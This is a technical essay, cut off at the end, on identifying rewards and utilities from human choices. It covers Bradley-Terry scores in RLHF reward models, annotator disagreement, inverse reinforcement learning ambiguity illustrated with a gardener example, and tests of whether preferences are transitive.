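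Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt can be shifted by a different constant. Suppose a reward model gives 4 to an answer about headaches and 1 to a poem. Subtracting 10 from the score of every response to the headache prompt leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but the answer now scores −6, below the poem. The annotators' comparisons fit both sets of scores equally well, so the scores can't show which of these two responses is better.

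The unknown constant for each prompt does not affect which response to that prompt scores highest, and some training methods never estimate it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows that a term that depends only on the prompt cancels out in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. But a developer who averages raw scores by topic to find where a model performs worst, or discards every response that scores below a single threshold, is relying on constants that the comparisons did not determine.

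### The condition on triples

Bradley-Terry scores exist only if the gaps between options add up. For any three options,

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A) = 0.

If A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 and 4 to 1. Multiplying them gives 28 to 3, so under the model A must beat C 90.3 percent of the time. A rate of 80 percent would refute the model, even though the majority choices would still rank A first and C last. This condition is much stricter than transitivity, which people also sometimes violate.

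Ten options form 45 pairs but have only nine free scores, which leaves 36 independent restrictions to test. Preference datasets for language models seldom allow this test. Whitfill and Slocum observe that these datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses, so there are no frequencies to check. If each prompt has only two responses, there are also no triples, and even if the comparison were repeated, some pair of scores would fit any frequency strictly between 0 and 100 percent.

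Scores can fit comparison data perfectly without measuring anyone's values. Pukdee and colleagues consider a dataset in which the winning response comes from one source and the losing response comes independently from another, such as a good text generator and a bad one. These comparisons satisfy the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The score of a response is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the good generator produces it divided by the probability that the bad one does, so the scores describe how somebody built the dataset.

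### How much of the scale comes from the assumed noise

In 1927, long before Bradley and Terry, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that people experience each option as a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and pick the option with the higher total at that moment. In the best-known version, the disturbances are independent and follow the same normal distribution. The rates of 70 and 80 percent correspond to value gaps of 0.524 and 0.842, measured in standard deviations of the difference between two disturbances. The gaps add up to 1.366, so A should beat C 91.4 percent of the time.

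Bradley-Terry predicts 90.3 percent. An experimenter who knew the other two rates exactly would still need about 3,000 comparisons of A with C to separate the two models' predictions by two standard errors. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, recounts that Luce knew the models were nearly indistinguishable on pairs. Bradley-Terry is a model of Thurstone's type in which the difference between two disturbances follows a logistic distribution. Thurstone regarded the normal curve as provisional and wrote that "triangular and other forms of distribution might be tried".

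The choice of curve matters most when preferences are lopsided. The last column of the table compares the score gap implied by a 99.9 percent preference with the gap implied by a 70 percent one.

| Disturbance to each option | Predicted rate of A over C | 99.9% gap as a multiple of the 70% gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 91.7% | 4.2 |
| Normal (Thurstone) | 91.4% | 5.9 |
| Double exponential (Bradley-Terry) | 90.3% | 8.2 |
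| Exponential | 88.0% | 12.2 |

All four curves give the same ranking of the options and similar predictions about A and C, but their estimates of the size of an almost unanimous preference differ by a factor of nearly three. If an analyst reports that one improvement is worth eight times another, that ratio may be a property of the logistic curve.

Choices from larger menus help to determine the curve. Yellott proves that several distributions of the individual disturbances reproduce Bradley-Terry on pairs, but only the double exponential also reproduces Luce's axiom for choices among three. He also shows that, among Thurstone's models, only the double exponential guarantees a seemingly harmless condition. The condition is that someone should be equally likely to take coffee whether she is offered one cup each of coffee, tea and milk or k identical cups of each. But the double exponential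 also implies Luce's axiom, including the implausible result about the second cup of tea. That result arises because Thurstone assumes that disturbances are independent, which is strange for two identical cups.

### A scale without a known noise curve

Debreu showed in 1958 that the analyst need not assume a curve if the options are varied enough. In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, he considered choice probabilities between pairs that meet three conditions:

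- Balance: p(a, b) + p(b, a) = 1.
- The quadruple condition: p(a, b) ≥ p(c, d) exactly when p(a, c) ≥ p(b, d).
- Solvability: if one option beats a with probability at most q, and another beats it with probability at least q, then some option beats it with probability exactly q.

Then there is a utility function u such that p(a, b) ≥ p(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d), and u is unique up to positive scaling and shift.

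Suppose a man prefers sweeter tea, up to a point. An experimenter finds the amount of sugar at which he chooses the sweetened cup over an unsweetened one 70 percent of the time, then the amount he chooses over the first amount 70 percent of the time, and so on. Each step adds the same amount of utility. The experimenter can then measure the noise curve by offering him cups that are two or more steps apart. He will pick a cup two steps sweeter 84.5 percent of the time if the curve is logistic, and 82 percent of the time if the disturbances are exponential.

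Solvability requires a continuum of options, or something close to it. A short list of responses to a prompt doesn't provide one, and many different scales usually fit its choice frequencies equally well. Debreu's utility fits a view that Baccelli and Mongin (2016) attribute to the philosopher Patrick Suppes, that utility represents differences in preference but remains empirically tied to choices. It also requires the assumption that equal choice frequencies reveal equal differences in value. Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice shows how that assumption can fail. Debreu's utility also needn't agree with von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

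### Random utility

A more cautious approach drops numerical gaps. A random utility model assigns a probability to each possible ranking of the options, and p(a, A) is the total probability of the rankings that put a above everything else in A. The rankings may come from different people or from one person whose mood changes. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that choices satisfying Luce's axiom have such a model when the options are countable, but many other patterns do too.

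Its predictions are correspondingly weak. In the earlier case where A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent, anyone who ranks C above A must also rank B above A or C above B. These two groups make up 30 and 20 percent of people, so C beats A at most half the time, and A could beat C at any rate from 50 to 100 percent. Bradley-Terry narrows this range to 90.3 percent by adding assumptions about noise.

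Pairwise data also do not determine how common each ranking is in a population. Suppose half of a population ranks the options A-B-C and the other half C-B-A. Every pairwise comparison splits 50-50, just as it would if the population were spread evenly over all six rankings. First choices from all three options would distinguish the two populations, because nobody in the first would pick B, while a third of the second would.

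For three options, pairwise choices and first choices together determine the whole mix. People who pick B over C, but don't pick B from all three, must rank the options A-B-C, so

share ranking A-B-C = p(B, {B, C}) − p(B, {A, B, C}).

This gives a half in the first population and a sixth in the second. It also makes the model refutable. Since a share can't be negative, removing A must never make B less popular. In 1960, H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak found the corresponding inequalities for larger sets. In 1978, Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that choices that satisfy all of them can be represented by a random utility model.

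With four options, even data on choices from every possible menu may not determine the mix of rankings in a population. Suppose one population is split evenly between the rankings A-B-C-D and B-A-D-C, and another between A-B-D-C and B-A-C-D. The two populations choose each option at the same rate from every menu. But the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population, and D to C in the second. Anonymous choices can't reveal how these preferences go together, but recording each person's choices from both pairs would.

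### When annotators differ

Developers usually fit one reward model to answers from many annotators. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that even if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, the group generally doesn't. Suppose half the annotators pick A over B and B over C 88 percent of the time, and hence A over C 98 percent of the time, while the other half answer at random. The group then picks A over B and B over C 69 percent of the time. A single set of Bradley-Terry scores matching those rates would imply 83 percent for A over C, but the group picks A over C only 74 percent of the time.

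Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons cannot determine how responses rank by average reward across types of people, so they cannot in general identify the response with the highest average. Suppose people pick A over B 60 percent of the time. Everyone might slightly favour A, with a reward gap between A and B of 0.4 in log-odds. Or four fifths of them might pick A three quarters of the time, a gap of 1.1, while the rest have a gap of −10 and almost always pick B. The average gap is then about −1.1, so B has the higher average reward. Averaging also assumes that a unit of reward means the same for everyone, which people's choices cannot establish.

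*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) proves that if each annotator makes only one pairwise comparison, the data cannot reveal which types of annotator there are, however many people take part. The paper assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as relevance and style, and that the weights vary from person to person. In the proof, half the annotators have some set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. Their choices cancel out, so every comparison splits 50-50, whatever the weights are.

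If each person instead picks a favourite from three responses, a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues implies that the distribution of weights is identified. The theorem requires that the responses vary enough in every feature, that they are assigned independently of people's tastes, and that extreme weights are sufficiently rare. Raheja and Pochhi overstate the result when they report that it shows rankings of three or more responses are necessary, because Chidambaram and colleagues also show that many varied pairwise comparisons from the same person can identify that person's weights. The number of comparisons required grows with the number of features, which is very large for a realistic reward model.

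Estimation remained difficult even with identification from triples. Chidambaram and colleagues ran a test on simulated users with three personality types, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Each user gave one answer. The researchers trained a separate language model for each type their algorithm inferred. For the two opposed types, the best of these models predicted preferences with 52 and 55 percent accuracy when trained on pairs, and 58 percent for both when trained on triples. Models trained on a large dataset with the true types labelled reached 76 and 77 percent.

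Knowing which answers came from the same person also helps. Shirali and colleagues use two labels per person to estimate how much tastes vary and to partly correct the usual training method. They can recover the average reward if a representative of every type labels each comparison. For independent Bradley-Terry choosers, the odds that all pick A rather than all pick B are the product of their individual odds, so the log-odds of a unanimous choice equal the sum of the differences in reward each assigns to A and B. This method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. In a test with three simulated types who cared only about length, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent.

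An even split may also conceal people who have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) distinguishes three quantities for each question: the average direction of preference, the amount of lasting disagreement between people, and the share of responses that don't fit either option. Anonymous forced choices identify only the average direction. Asking the same annotators again identifies lasting disagreement, because people with settled opposing views repeat their answers and people who are guessing do not, provided that annotators aren't remembering their first answers. Letting annotators abstain identifies the share of responses that fit neither option.

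### Trade-offs across prompts

Even if annotators all agree and the data show exactly which response is better on every prompt, a developer can't always tell which of two language models is better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove this with two models that differ on only two prompts, each model being better on one. Suppose the first gives safer medical advice and the second writes a better poem. One developer cares more about the advice and another about the poem, but both rank the responses to each prompt the same way. Their datasets are therefore identical, so any algorithm selects the same model for both and must be wrong for one of them.

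The proof concerns ordinal feedback, which records only which response is better. Choice frequencies would add the size of each gap in log-odds, but these sizes depend on the assumed noise curve and may not reflect how much an improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to state payments, which are cardinal feedback because they also record how much better the response is. If every dollar has the same value, a payment of $5 for better advice outweighs payments of $1 each for three better poems. With payments for every pair of responses, the rewards are unique up to one common multiplier and a constant for each prompt. The constants don't affect the choice between models, because every model answers the same prompts.

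The proof depends on the assumption about money. If we assume only that people offer more for larger improvements, a payment of $5 shows that the better advice is worth more than any one of the poems, but not that it is worth more than all three together.

Whitfill and Slocum asked experienced annotators to judge pairs of models that differed on three prompts, few enough for the annotators to state which model they preferred overall. Training on stated payments selected a preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, and training on ordinal choices did so in 83 percent. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, in which training on payments selected a preferred model 92 percent of the time and training on ordinal choices did so 33 percent of the time. The annotators reported that stating a payment took 6 to 10 percent longer than making a simple choice.

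No money changed hands, so the figures may not match what people would really pay. For their larger dataset, the researchers also divided each annotator's figures by that annotator's standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale. This removes differences in how much annotators care about the quality of responses.

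## Recovering rewards from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer rewards from observed actions. The hard part is separating an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to, because a person's actions often affect which choices she will face later, and she may act with both in mind.

Suppose a gardener with a tray of seedlings can sell them for a reward of 1, or plant them for a reward of 0 now and 3 at harvest, one season later. The problem ends after a sale or a harvest. This is a Markov decision process. It has states (seedlings in hand, crop in the ground), actions, and dynamics, which are the probabilities that an action a in state s leads to each possible next state s′. The reward function R(s, a, s′) can depend on the state, the action, and the next state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0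 and 1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

If the gardener's discount factor is 0.9, planting is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to her and selling is worth 1. These totals are the actions' Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total discounted reward she expects if she takes it now and chooses optimally afterwards. The value of a state is its highest Q-value, which is 2.7 here.

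### Trivial solutions

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. If rewards depend only on the current state, an agent receives the same immediate reward whatever it does. Its policy is then optimal exactly when, in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the action the policy prescribes as under any other action.

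Many reward functions pass this test, including some that explain nothing. If the reward is zero everywhere, every action is equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. If rewards may also depend on actions, a reward for planting and nothing else fits a gardener who always plants, although it implies that she has no interest in the harvest. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin, which can be found by linear programming. This rule breaks the tie between reward functions, but the gardener's behaviour provides no evidence for it.

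Zero reward fits any behaviour only because the analyst assumed that people always choose optimally. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and colleagues (2021) object that this example gives the false impression that rewards can never be identified. If people instead choose noisily, but choose better actions more often, a gardener with no preferences would plant and sell equally often, so one who plants 85 percent of the time must have some preference.

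### Two changes that behaviour cannot reveal

Some ambiguity remains even with noise. Potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and changes the reward function to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

After discounting, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only the starting state's potential remains, so the total reward for every course of action from that state changes by the same amount.

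If the crop in the ground has a potential of −10 and every other state has a potential of 0, the reward for planting becomes 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and the reward for harvesting becomes 3 + 10 = 13. This second gardener hates planting and loves harvesting, but planting is still worth −9 + 0.9 × 13 = 2.7 to her, so she behaves like the first gardener.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proved that neither shaping nor multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes the optimal policy, whatever the dynamics. They also proved that any other change can make the resulting policy suboptimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

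In a known environment, more changes to the reward leave behaviour unchanged. If frost kills half of all new plantings, a reward of 4 for planting a seedling that survives and 0 for one that dies has the same average as a reward of 2 in both cases. The gardener must decide before she knows about the frost, so she would make the same choices under either reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the term S′-redistribution for any change that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state. This includes arbitrary changes to the rewards for outcomes that never occur.

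### What the three standard models determine

Skalse and Abate derive the exact ambiguity for the three behavioural models that most of the field uses:

- An optimal person takes only actions with the highest Q-value.
- A Boltzmann-rational person takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's Q-value and a larger β means fewer mistakes.
- A maximum causal entropy person maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping her choices random. She therefore tends to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin, such as a train journey with several tight connections.

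With β and α equal to 1, both noisy models predict that the gardener plants about 85 percent of the time, whether they use her true rewards or the shaped ones.

| Behavioural model | Reward functions that give the same policy differ by | What the policy determines in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy | Shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
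| Optimal | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state | The best policies only |

The last column follows from another of their theorems, which states that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. The noisy models leave only shaping and redistribution undetermined if the analyst knows β or α. If β is unknown, doubling it has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, so the scale can't be recovered either, but the ranking still can.

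Optimal behaviour is less informative. Suppose the gardener can also give the seedlings away. If she always plants them, we can infer that planting is best, but not whether she would rather sell them or give them away. Even the set of best policies can be identified only if she takes every optimal action at least occasionally. If two actions are equally good and she always takes the same one, her behaviour looks like that of someone who prefers it. An observer who sees her actions rather than her whole policy also learns little about states she never enters. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in those states can vary widely, as long as avoiding them remains optimal.

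As in the Bradley-Terry model, the extra information comes from the frequency of mistakes, so it depends on the assumed form of the noise.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the remaining ambiguity by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions, a reward function that depends only on the state and action has nk unknown values. A policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to one, so one unknown per state remains. For the maximum entropy model, they prove that for any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy.

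### When the environment changes

This ambiguity doesn't matter if the goal is to reproduce the gardener's behaviour in the same garden, but copying her policy would do that without a reward function. Cao and colleagues connect the case for inferring rewards to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do. An analyst who knows only the current rules therefore can't predict what people will do after a change, but one who knows their rewards should be able to.

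Skalse and Abate prove that the ambiguity can defeat this purpose. For any two different discount factors, some pair of reward functions produces the same behaviour under one but has different optimal policies under the other. The only exception is when actions never affect what happens next, so no action can trade immediate reward for later reward. The theorem applies to any behavioural model whose predictions are unaffected by shaping, including all three standard ones.

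For example, the two gardeners both value planting at 2.7 when the discount factor is 0.9, so an analyst who sees them only at that discount factor cannot tell them apart. At 0.5, planting is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 under the true rewards, which is still more than selling. Under the shaped rewards it is worth −9 + 0.5 × 13 = −2.5, so the gardener with those rewards sells.

A much smaller change in the discount factor can have the same effect if the potential is larger in magnitude. With a potential of −200, the rewards are −180 for planting and 203 for harvesting, so planting is again worth 2.7 at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.89 it is worth only 0.67, which is less than selling.

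A corresponding theorem covers changes in dynamics. If redistribution does not affect a model's predictions, then two reward functions can fit the same behaviour yet have different optimal policies in the new environment whenever its dynamics differ from the old ones, even in a single state. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right takes it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. In a version of their example, one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves and another gives −1, 5 and −1 respectively, so both average 1. Both functions reverse these signs for moves to the left and give 0 for moves straight up or down, which makes them equivalent on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every attempted move succeeds, the first favours moving right and the second favours moving left.

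Skalse and colleagues had already shown that the original behaviour may place no constraint on the expected rewards of actions whose dynamics have changed. For any values assigned to those expected rewards, some reward function fits the original behaviour and produces exactly those values in the new environment.

These worst-case results show that behaviour alone can't guarantee a good outcome after a change, but a particular algorithm may still find a reward function that works. Few people would expect a gardener to value planting at −180 and harvesting at 203, and an algorithm that favours small or simple rewards would avoid such numbers. Skalse and Abate confirm that restricting the candidate reward functions can help. For example, if only one transition in the environment has a reward, no two candidates differ by shaping. But the true reward function must also satisfy the restriction,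 and the gardener's does not, because she values both the sale and the harvest.

A more natural restriction is that rewards depend only on the state and action, not on the outcome. This rules out redistribution alone, but not redistribution combined with shaping. Suppose frost never struck while the analyst was watching, but now kills half of all plantings. Under the true rewards, planting is worth 0.9 × ½ × 3 = 1.35, so the gardener should still plant. Under the shaped rewards, which satisfy the restriction, planting is worth −9 + 0.9 × ½ × 13 = −3.15.

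Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, accept that many reward functions will fit the observed behaviour and propose a rule for choosing an "average" policy for a new setting. Like Ng and Russell's tie-breaking rule, this determines what to do but doesn't identify what the person wants.

### The same problem in econometrics

Economists study a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice. In 1987, John Rust analysed the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. Waiting saved money now but raised the risk of a costly breakdown later. In Rust's model, Zurcher's apparently inconsistent choices result from factors that he could see and the analyst could not. If these factors follow the double exponential distribution, the model gives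 the same choice probabilities as maximum causal entropy.

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to convert choice frequencies into differences in value between actions. If a gardener plants 85 percent of the time, the log-odds give a difference of 1.7, for example between a value of 2.7 for planting and 1 for not planting. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that to recover utilities from these differences, the analyst must fix the discount factor, the noise distribution, and the utility of one reference action in every state.

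The gardener example shows why each is necessary. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a harvest reward of 5.4, planting is again worth 2.7, so we can't tell from her choices whether she is patient or is impatient but likes harvests more. In his main analysis, Rust set the monthly discount factor at 0.9999 instead of inferring Zurcher's patience from his decisions. Under a different noise distribution, the 85 percent would imply a different gap in value, as with the noise curves for pairwise comparisons.

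Fixing the reference action's reward settles the one unknown that Cao and colleagues found in each state. Suppose the analyst sets the reward for selling to zero and does the same for harvesting, the only action available once the crop is planted. The reward for planting must then be 1.7. This reproduces the gardener's behaviour perfectly but implies that she plants for its own sake. If frost began to kill 70 percent of plantings, the analyst would predict that she would still plant 85 percent of the time. Under her true rewards, planting would be worth 0.81, and she would plant about 45 percent of the time.

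Fixing the reward of a reference action therefore gives a unique answer, but that answer may be wrong. Economists can sometimes defend the choice with outside information, such as the price of a replacement engine. Machine learning researchers may make a similar assumption without stating it. Cao and colleagues observe that a common maximum entropy method in effect assumes that the person considers only immediate rewards. The analyst who set the harvest reward to zero made the same mistake about the gardener.

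### Watching the same person in several environments

A better source of information is the same person's behaviour under different conditions. Suppose the analyst watches the gardener in a year without frost and again when frost kills half of all plantings. Let h be the reward for harvesting and d the reward for planting minus the reward for selling. She plants 85 percent of the time in the first year and 59 percent in the second, so the differences in value are 1.7 and 0.35:

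d + 0.9h = 1.7
d + 0.45h = 0.35

Subtracting gives 0.45h = 1.35, so h is 3 and d is −1. The shaped rewards no longer fit, because they predict she would almost never plant in the second year.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for people who follow the maximum entropy model. Two policies that arise from the same reward function under different dynamics or discount factors determine that function up to an added constant, provided that the two environments are "value-distinguishing". To check this condition, consider functions w and w̃ that assign a number to each state and satisfy

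w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state s and action a,

where E and Ẽ are averages over the next state under the two sets of dynamics. The environments are value-distinguishing if at least one of w and w̃ must then be constant. This is a system with one equation for each combination of state and action, and two unknowns per state, so it usually holds if actions have sufficiently varied effects. The gardener's two years just miss it, because no action leads back to the tray of seedlings. An amount added to the rewards for both planting and selling therefore remains undetermined, though it can't affect her choice between them.

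The two environments should also differ substantially. If frost killed only 1 percent of plantings in the second year, an error of 0.05 in the measured change in log-odds would shift the estimate of h by more than 5, compared with about 0.1 when frost kills half. Cao and colleagues make the general point that the estimate's precision depends on how well conditioned the equations are, meaning how little they amplify such errors.

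This remedy also requires that the gardener's rewards be the same in both years and that the analyst know her discount factor and the dynamics she expects. An experimenter can change the dynamics but can't easily change a person's patience, and using two people with different patience requires that they share a reward function. The theorem also assumes that rewards depend only on states and actions. If the gardener minds losing plants to frost, an analyst can't use her choices under different frost rates to separate that dislike from her feelings about planting and harvesting, but can still use them to predict how she would respond to other frost rates.

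Combining different kinds of data from one environment may also help. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together narrow the candidate rewards further than either does alone whenever each rules out some that the other does not. But they find that most common sources leave similar ambiguities when the environment stays fixed, which is a reason to vary the environment.

### Comparing clips of behaviour

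Researchers can also show people two short clips of behaviour, called segments, and ask which is better. The usual model applies Bradley-Terry to the sum of the rewards in each segment. Skalse and colleagues show that if people follow this model exactly, noisy comparisons between all possible segments, including comparisons of a single step with no steps at all, identify the exact reward of every possible transition. Even shaping can then be detected, because a person who sees planting by itself would judge it differently if its reward were −9 rather than 0.

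*Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that under more realistic conditions, the summed-reward model may fail to identify even the best policy. One such condition is the absence of noise. Suppose a safe action has a reward of 0, and a risky action is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. The risky action is better on average. If the prize were 9, the safe action would be better, but people who never make mistakes would rank winning first, the safe outcome second and losing last in both cases. Their rankings reveal an ordinal utility function, but choices under risk require a cardinal one, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Comparisons of lotteries over whole courses of behaviour would supply the missing information.

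The same failure can occur without any risk if the segments are too short. For example, a two-step detour is better than a direct route with a penalty of 3 if each detour step has a penalty of 1, and worse if each has a penalty of 2. In both cases, people who compare single steps prefer either step of the detour to the direct route.

A different problem arises when tasks can vary in length but the segments being compared cannot. Adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both segments' totals equally, so comparisons can't identify the constant, even when the choices are noisy. But the constant can change which policy is best. If the true reward is −1 per step until a vehicle reaches its destination, adding 2 makes it +1 per step, and the best policy is then never to arrive. Skalse and colleagues' result avoids this problem only because it allows comparisons between segments of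 different lengths.

Finally, segments of a single step don't reveal the discount factor. They could show that the gardener's rewards for planting, selling and harvesting are 0, 1 and 3, up to a constant, but planting is the better choice only if her discount factor exceeds one third. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known methods for training language models on human preferences used segments of length one. The discount factor matters for these models if the response that people judged affects what happens later, but not if the exchange ends there.

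Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the quality of decisions instead. In their example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The second has the lower sum of rewards so far, though most people would probably prefer it. Their model replaces the sum of rewards with regret, which adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available:

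regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)],

where V* is the value of the state under optimal behaviour and Q* is the Q-value of the action. Planting has a regret of 0 for the gardener, and selling has a regret of 2.7 − 1 = 1.7. The model requires only that people choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and that they split evenly when regrets are equal.

The identification proof uses the fact that regret is never negative and is zero exactly when every action in a segment is optimal. Unlimited comparisons show which segments rank highest, and therefore which actions are optimal in each state. Those actions determine the set of optimal policies. The theorem covers people who make no mistakes, tasks of variable length and an unknown discount factor.

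This identification is weak, however, because it guarantees only the right optimal policies in the same environment. Shaping and redistribution leave regret unchanged, so Skalse and Abate's transfer theorems apply to the regret model too. Unlike the summed-reward model, it can't rule out the gardener who hates planting. Which model is more useful depends partly on how people make such comparisons.

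To test whether regret or summed reward better predicts people's preferences, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare segments of a delivery van's journey across a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted small amounts. After excluding people who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These errors are roughly equivalent to assigning probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 percent to the answers people gave.

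The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when the researchers trained on small subsets of the data. Both models succeeded with larger subsets. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, and these participants had practised the task and learned the dollar value of every outcome beforehand. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people apply rewards they have been taught than about how they express values that only they know.

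## Whether human choices are transitive

The theorems on purchases, comparisons and behaviour all assume that a person's choices reflect a transitive ranking, given by a utility function, a set of scores or a reward function. If someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, no ranking fits all three choices. But one such cycle is weak evidence of cyclic preferences, because people often answer the same question differently when asked again. Suppose a woman ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, and has an independent one-in-ten chance of answering each question wrongly. Her three answers will form a cycle 9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for someone who answers at random. Researchers therefore ask each question many times and test whether the frequencies of the answers are consistent with transitive preferences.

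### Three conditions on choice frequencies

If p(A, B) is how often a person picks A over B, the main conditions are:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least ½, then p(A, C) is at least ½.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same circumstances, p(A, C) is at least as large as the larger of p(A, B) and p(B, C).
- The triangle inequality: p(A, B) + p(B, C) − p(A, C) ≤ 1.

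The triangle inequality holds for random utility models, where every choice follows some transitive ranking but the ranking may change from one choice to the next. For example, someone who picks A over B 90 percent of the time, and B over C 90 percent of the time, must pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. When every question forces a choice, the inequality also means that the three frequencies around a cycle, p(A, B), p(B, C) and p(C, A), can't sum to more than 2.

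Which conditions hold depends on why the answers vary:

| Source of the choices | Weak | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scores with Bradley-Terry noise or Thurstone's standard noise | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| One fixed ranking, with errors on fewer than half the answers to each question | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| A changing mixture of transitive rankings, without errors | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |

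Strong stochastic transitivity can fail even when a person's preferences contain no cycle. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) recounts an old example of a person who is indifferent between trips to Paris and Rome, and so picks each half the time. She always picks Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone, but between Rome plus a dollar and Paris she still picks each half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require her to pick Rome plus a dollar over Paris every time. Her choices therefore don't fit the Bradley-Terry model.

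Weak stochastic transitivity can fail even if a person's ranking is transitive on every occasion. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an academic who meets a student three times a week. She always chooses the meeting place nearest to where she is teaching that day:

| Day | Ranking by distance | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A-B-C | A | B | A |
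| Wednesday | B-C-A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C-A-B | A | C | C |

Suppose a person ranks three options in the order A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on the next and C, A, B on the third. Her ranking is transitive each day, but over the three days she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. These frequencies add up to 2, the most that the triangle inequality allows. If each were 70 percent, they would add up to 2.1, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in majority voting in 1785, with three voters in place of three days.

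The triangle inequality can also fail when a person's true preferences are transitive but their choices contain errors. In another of Birnbaum's examples, a person always ranks A above B and B above C, but errs on 10 percent of choices between A and B, 10 percent between B and C, and 30 percent between A and C. The person therefore chooses A over B with frequency 0.9, B over C with frequency 0.9, and C over A with frequency 0.3. These add up to 2.1, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 2.

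Evidence against transitivity is much stronger if both conditions fail on the same three options, so that all three frequencies around the cycle are above one half and add up to more than 2. Even a changing mixture of rankings combined with errors can't produce this, as long as the person errs on each question less than half the time and equally often in both directions. Such errors move the frequencies closer to one half, so without them the total would be even higher.

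### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tested whether he could produce reliable cycles in people's choices. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with each step raising the chance of winning by 1/24 and cutting the prize by 25 cents. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the shaded part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore small differences in the chance and choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but to choose the better chance when comparing the two ends of the series.

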